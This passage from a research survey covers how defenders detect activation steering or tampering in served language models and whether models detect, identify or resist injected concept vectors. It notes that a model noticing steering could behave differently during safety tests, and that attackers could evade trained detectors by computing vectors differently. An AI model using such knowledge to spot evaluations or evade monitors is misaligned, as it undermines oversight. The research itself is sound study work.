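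Distance was also a poor way to identify harmless edits. In a small artificial network, distance thresholds that caught 90% of pernicious cases also flagged 93% to 100% of edits that did not affect later layers. The test on later neurons flagged none of those edits.

The high scores in the middle column result partly from the experiment's design, since limiting neurons to their natural range disables pathways that require neurons to leave it. When every neuron stayed in range, the basic version scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. The variant did better in most cases, but on the pronoun task it scored near chance in Qwen and only slightly higher in GPT-2. Running one GPT-2 experiment on different hardware changed some scores by up to 0.21.

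The test would be hard to use as a general monitor because it needs a choice between two known answers, natural examples of each, and a second run of the model. An open-ended answer has no comparable set of natural runs with the same output.

### Recomputing the answer

A defender with a trusted copy of the model can rerun the computation and look for differences. Karvonen and colleagues do this using only the output text and shared random numbers for sampling. In the sampling method they study, the server adds random noise to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. With the same noise, the trusted copy should nearly always pick the same token.

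Suppose the trusted copy's totals are 3.2 for "tower", 2.9 for "bridge" and 0.5 for "iron". If the provider reports "tower", the mismatch score is 0. The score is 0.3 for "bridge", which a small numerical difference might explain, and 2.7 for "iron", which is much harder to explain. Averaging the scores over many tokens reveals small but consistent differences from the trusted copy.

Within 300 output tokens, the method detected 4-bit quantization with an AUROC above 0.999, counting only thresholds with a false alarm rate of at most 1%. Subtler changes, such as storing the key-value cache in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The method needs many tokens because even a misconfigured model often picks the expected token more than 95% of the time.

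Comparing internal states needs far fewer tokens. The provider compresses each activation into a short list of numbers, called a fingerprint, and the defender computes the same fingerprint with the trusted copy. Karvonen and colleagues' version detected 4-bit quantization after two tokens. *TOPLOC*, an earlier fingerprint method, reports 100% accuracy in detecting a changed model, prompt or precision. Karvonen and colleagues say TOPLOC's single threshold misses small changes such as quantization, but when they trained a classifier on its fingerprints, the classifier detected 4-bit quantization with few tokens.

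None of these tests included steering. A steering vector half as long as the activation should be visible in an honest fingerprint taken after the edit. But matching fingerprints don't prove that the model wrote the text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that a dishonest provider could produce text by any method and compute valid fingerprints afterward. Checking the choice of each token addresses this problem, provided the edit changes enough tokens.

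Outputs can also differ when no one has edited the activations. Computers round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt on a Qwen model produced 80 different answers, even with greedy decoding. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that such differences can be regular enough to identify a provider's hardware and software from text alone. A consistent mismatch may therefore come from a different type of GPU rather than from edited activations.

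Defenders can allow for this by including several honest setups in the baseline, but that can hide small changes. For one Qwen model, the token test could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 when the baseline combined different GPUs. When the hardware and software matched, the test detected the difference within a few thousand tokens.

A hardware fault can also cause a real mismatch. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one bit per run in three models and found that average accuracy fell by up to about 5 percentage points. They conclude that early and middle layers correct many faults, while the last three or four don't. The contrast was modest for Phi on science questions, where accuracy was 85.2% without faults, 81.3% to 82.2% with faults in the first 29 layers, and 80.2% to 80.4% with faults in the last three. Faults sometimes made a DeepSeek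 model switch from English to Chinese.

Rerunning the request on the same server can help separate these causes. A momentary computation fault should disappear, while a steering vector in the serving software should have the same effect again. A flipped bit in the stored weights could also persist, so a repeated mismatch doesn't prove that someone tampered with the model.

Cryptographic proofs could offer stronger guarantees, but they are far too slow for routine use. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, or about six days for a 200-token answer.

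### When tampering is rare

A detector can be accurate and still produce almost nothing but false alarms. Suppose it catches 99% of tampered requests and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones, and one request in 100,000 is tampered with. Ten million requests would give these results:

| | Requests | Alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tampered | 100 | 99 |
| Normal | 9,999,900 | 99,999 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 100,098 |

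At a false alarm rate of 1%, only about one alarm in a thousand is genuine. For half to be genuine, the rate would have to fall to about 0.001%. An AUROC doesn't show whether a detector can achieve this, because it averages over all thresholds, including ones with far too many false alarms.

A second test can help if its mistakes are independent of the first's. With the same error rates, it would confirm the alarms on 98 of the tampered requests and about 1,000 of the normal ones, so about one confirmed alarm in 11 would be genuine. Two distance measures may help much less. In Johnston and colleagues' experiments, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with that of the count of new SAE features. This suggests that the detectors make much the same distinctions, so they would probably share many false alarms.

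Rare tampering is also hard to find by spot checks. If a defender recomputes a random 1% of requests, a single tampered request has a 1% chance of being among them. With 100 tampered requests, the chance of checking at least one is 63%.

Detection works much better if a provider steers every request, because the defender can combine thousands of tokens into one test of the provider instead of judging each answer separately. The relevant base rate is then the share of providers that tamper, which could be far higher than one in 100,000.

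## Whether the model itself notices the edit

The later layers of an edited model compute directly from the altered activations, whereas a customer who sees only text has to infer an edit from its effects. The model might therefore be able to report that an edit occurred (detection), name the concept the edit represents (identification), or continue its task despite the edit (resistance). Detection matters for safety tests in which researchers steer a model to act as if it were deployed, because a model that detects the steering could behave differently during the test.

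A model that names the concept behind an edit hasn't necessarily detected the edit. Adding a vector for "bread" to the activations makes the word "bread" more likely, so the model may name the right concept by guessing. A model may also report an edit correctly and still give the wrong answer that the edit promotes.

A detection rate means little without the false positive rate, which is the share of unedited runs in which the model reports an edit.

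### Injected concepts in Claude

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments that Anthropic first published in October 2025. For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a vector for that word. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. In the edited trials, Lindsey added the vector at one layer, from just before the question to the end of the answer.

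An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the network. The production models gave no false positives in 100 unedited trials, which is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 3%.

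At low strengths, Opus 4.1 usually denied detecting anything. It detected the edit most often at strengths of 2 and 4, but still failed in most trials. At higher strengths, the concept dominated the answer. With the vector for "dust", the model described a faint speck of dust as if it could see one. At still higher strengths, it often produced garbled text.

The explanation in the prompt also mattered. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had detected the concept.

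### Between no report and garbled output

A simple statistical model in *Steering Awareness* helps explain why detection begins abruptly as strength increases. Suppose natural activations follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix Σ, and a detector already knows the steering direction v. The best such detector has a signal-to-noise ratio of

SNR = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

which is the Mahalanobis length of the edit. If the detector's threshold allows 1% false positives, it catches 9% of edits at a ratio of 1, 37% at 2 and 95% at 4. Because it ignores variation in other directions, it can catch an edit that barely changes the Mahalanobis distance over thousands of dimensions. The pattern in a real model was similar. After training to report edits, Gemma 2 9B detected none at a strength of 0.5, 56% at 1 and 94% at 2.

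The upper limit is the strength at which the edit makes the model worse at answering questions in general. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* measured both limits for edits that carry no meaning. The researchers applied dropout or noise to the activations of one of two sentences and asked eight models which sentence was affected. They set the lower limit just below the strength at which accuracy on this task first differed from chance, and the upper limit just below the strength at which accuracy on easy comprehension questions fell under 95%. For Gaussian noise, the upper limit was only about 2 to 4.5 times the lower one.

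Every model located strong enough disturbances with about 80% accuracy or more, and most reached 100%. The models were also shown a single sentence and asked whether it had been disturbed. Without a disturbance, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the upper limit for noise, most answered "yes" at least 95.9% of the time.

### Detection without identification

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. The table shows the detection and identification rates at the layer where each was highest. For Qwen, the two rates peaked at different layers.

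| Model | Detection | Correct identification | False positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

These detection rates aren't comparable with Lindsey's 20%, because Lindsey also required the model to identify the right concept and counted incoherent answers as failures. Lederman and Mahowald excluded incoherent answers, which may have meant excluding most answers at some combinations of layer and strength. The false positive tests were also small. Zero false positives out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%.

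The models' wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer. Correct ones came later, after about 43 words for one of the injection layers. Stopping the steering at the end of the prompt hardly changed detection, but the model then mentioned the right concept much less often after edits in middle and late layers. Much of the apparent identification therefore seems to come from continued steering, which eventually pushes the right word into the answer.

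Some information about an injected concept survives after steering stops. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed an earlier part of the conversation, then asked it to pick the injected concept from a shuffled list of nine. They read its choice by applying the unembedding matrix to activations from a late layer. With the best prompt, the choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17. The model often identified "death" and "truth" but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that a lasting effect of the edit isn't the same as recognizing it, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

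### How an edit leads to a "yes"

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced detection in Gemma 3 27B through features of its feed-forward blocks:

1. The injected vector activates many features in the layers just after the edit. Each responds to edits in certain directions, and different concepts activate different ones.
2. Together, these "evidence carriers" suppress a smaller set of "gate" features in later layers, which normally promote the answer "no".
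3. If the suppression is strong enough, the model answers "yes".

To test this, Macar and colleagues reset the leading gates to their unedited values during edited runs, which lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from edited runs into unedited ones made the model report an injection up to 25.1% of the time, although there was none. When the researchers wrote the beginning of a "yes" answer for the model, resetting the gates lowered its success at naming the concept only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detection and identification therefore appear to use largely different mechanisms.

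The base model, before any training as an assistant, reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, which has public checkpoints from every stage of training, the ability to distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one first appeared after direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Later training may also teach models to deny having internal states. Removing the direction associated with refusal from Gemma's activations raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. A constant vector trained to improve detection raised it by 74.7 percentage points on new concepts without adding false positives. A low detection rate can therefore mean that the model has the information but doesn't report it.

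### Other explanations for a correct report

An edit might make "yes" more likely for any question. Hahami and colleagues found this in Llama 3.1 8B. Their strongest early edit raised the logit of "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 for the question about injection and by 3.22 for factual questions whose answer was "no". The same edit produced an apparent detection accuracy of 97.3% after correction for the model's usual preference for "no".

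Larger models pass this test more often. Lindsey found that injection did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. Lederman and Mahowald used control questions closer to the original and got mixed results. At many layers, a steered Qwen was as likely to report that another model had been injected as to report its own injection. At one of the better layers, it reported an injected thought more often than it reported feeling as though it had hands, but it still reported the latter in 29% of coherent answers.

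Asking where the edit occurred avoids the bias toward "yes". Hahami and colleagues edited one of ten sentences, and Llama 3.1 8B picked the right one up to 88% of the time. But locating an edit may not require much introspection. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) edited one of nine sentences and trained a linear classifier to find it from the model's activation at the end of the prompt. Even in a network with random weights, the classifier was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. Early in the model's training, the classifier reached 98.3% while the model's own answers were still at chance. The edit therefore leaves a trace that is easy to detect, and a model that learns to report it need not have any broader access to its own computation.

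A model might also infer the edit from strange words in its own answer. Lindsey reduces this problem by requiring that the model report the edit before naming the concept, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues rule it out. They steered the model only while it filled the key-value cache for a fixed exchange, then removed the vector and measured the probability of "yes" as the next word. The text was identical with and without the edit, so any difference had to come from the cached keys and values.

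Models can sometimes detect the edit, but this depends heavily on the prompt and the model. With a plain prompt, the edit raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, the edit raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The edit also barely changed responses to questions with obvious answers, but it shifted responses to some confusing factual questions by up to 25.8 percentage points. In Llama 3.3 70B, the same document lowered accuracy.

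The hardest objection to answer is that the model detects something unusual but does not distinguish an edit from an odd prompt. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested this with a third type of trial, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept but its activations were left unedited. Lindsey's basic result had held in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, yet both models often classified these prompts as injections. When the researchers added "manipulated prompt" as a possible answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart.

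Singh and colleagues argue that correct reports alone can't establish introspection, but they don't conclude that models lack it. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever an activation norm exceeded a threshold would also detect many edits. False positives are a more practical problem for anyone who wants to use a model's reports to detect tampering. The near-zero rates come from ordinary prompts, and unusual prompts could trigger many more false positives.

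Some evidence suggests that models can detect more than the mere presence of a disturbance. In the study of dropout and noise, two Qwen models that were given no examples became better at naming which of the two they had received as its strength increased. For most of the models, the researchers also ruled out the explanation that the disturbed sentence simply seemed less probable. These controls show sensitivity to the type of disturbance, but they don't include a prompt designed to imitate an edit.

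### Training a model to report steering

The *Steering Awareness* study fine-tuned seven models to report edits to their activations. Half of the detection examples contained a concept vector, and the model had to name the concept. The rest contained a vector with a misleading prompt, random noise, or no edit, and the model had to learn not to report noise. The study trained the models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. It edited activations only at the last prompt token, at about two thirds of the network's depth.

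| Model | Detection before training | Detection after | Identification after | Change in steering success (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% | +13.6 |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% | not tested |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% | +25.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% | not tested |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% | +4.3 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% | +12.6 |
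| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% | +9.6 |

None of the trained models gave a false positive on clean inputs, but they had learned to detect a particular family of vectors rather than edits in general. In Gemma 2 9B, the detection rate was 89% for vectors made with the method used in training, at least 89% for closely aligned vectors from four other methods, and 1% for vectors based on the direction of greatest variance, even though all the vectors had the same length. An attacker could avoid detection by computing the vector differently.

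Training also damaged Gemma's other abilities. Its accuracy fell from 73.9% to 51.1% on MMLU and from 82.8% to 13.0% on GSM8K. Applying only 90% of the weight change kept detection at 100% in that test and raised GSM8K accuracy to 33.2%.

The researchers propose that the trained model gradually rotates different injected vectors toward a shared detection direction. For 18 new concepts in Gemma 2 9B, they subtracted the activation in an unedited run from the activation in an edited one at successive layers. The average cosine similarity between this difference and the detection direction rose from about 0.2 at layer 28, where they made the edit, to about 0.75 at layer 41, the last layer.

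A single affine map, which multiplies the injected vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector, predicted the difference at the last layer with a cosine similarity of 0.85. Simply rescaling the injected vector gave 0.44. When the researchers skipped the layers in between and added the predicted difference directly at layer 41, the model reported an edit with probability 0.503, almost the same as the 0.502 in a fully steered run. Adding the original vector there gave only 0.326. The predicted difference is therefore enough to produce the report.

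The base model transforms injected vectors in a similarly predictable way, but the resulting direction doesn't trigger a report in the trained model. Fine-tuning seems to redirect an existing transformation toward an output the model can put into words.

### Detection doesn't bring resistance

The last column of the table comes from a test with 150 factual questions. The researchers steered each model toward a specific wrong answer and counted how often it gave that answer. All five models they tested became easier to steer after detection training.

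Part of this increase comes from better fluency under steering. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent, so they couldn't count as the intended wrong answer. The trained model stayed fluent and gave that answer more often. In a test with harmful requests, the trained Qwen complied 32 to 36 percentage points more often than the original at every steering strength. But it already complied with 23% of requests without steering, compared with 1% for the original, so much of the difference reflects weaker safety training. Fine-tuning a control model on unrelated data would show how much of the added susceptibility comes from learning to detect edits.

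Some models resist steering without being trained to. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) tested five Llama and Gemma models by asking them to explain everyday topics while steering every generated token toward an unrelated SAE feature. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes interrupted itself with phrases like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question while the steering continued. It restarted its answer in 7.4% of cases, and the new attempt was better about half the time, or in 3.8% of all answers. The other models recovered this way in less than 1% of answers. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 answers.

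These recoveries also occur only within a limited range of steering strengths, because weak steering gives the model nothing to correct and strong steering makes it repeat itself. In a test of ten strengths, recovery was most common slightly below the strength at which first attempts averaged 30 out of 100 for relevance.

McKenzie and colleagues then found 26 SAE features whose activity differed between answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one. Setting these features to zero during steering lowered the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5% and the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while zeroing similar random features raised the recovery rate slightly, to 4.2%. The 26 features therefore contribute to recovery, but most restarts don't depend on them.

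When the model restarts an answer, it may be responding to its own off-topic text rather than to the edit itself. To test this, the researchers had an unsteered copy of the model continue the openings of steered answers that had later recovered, as if it had written them. The unsteered model corrected itself in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in the matching steered runs. Its corrections succeeded about 95% of the time, compared with about 50% under steering. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and continued steering makes recovery harder.

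The text itself may not fully explain why the model stays on topic after a restart. McKenzie and colleagues compared relevance scores for steered text in 447 recovered answers with scores for steered text that followed other openings.

| What came before the steered text | Relevance score |
| --- | --- |
| No opening text | 8.7 |
| An on-topic passage of matching length from an unsteered run | 30.4 |
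| The model's own correction | 54.5 |

The on-topic passage accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from internal resistance to the edit, or the words of the correction might guide the model better than a general passage does. Selection may also inflate the last score, since these answers were chosen for having recovered. Generating several new continuations from each correction would remove this bias.

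Instructions and training can make restarts more common without making them more successful. Telling Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it went off topic raised its restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7% and its recovery rate from 3.8% to 14.8%, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on artificial examples of self-correction also made restarts more common but no more likely to succeed. None of these training examples involved active steering, so the model could not learn from them how to work against an edit.
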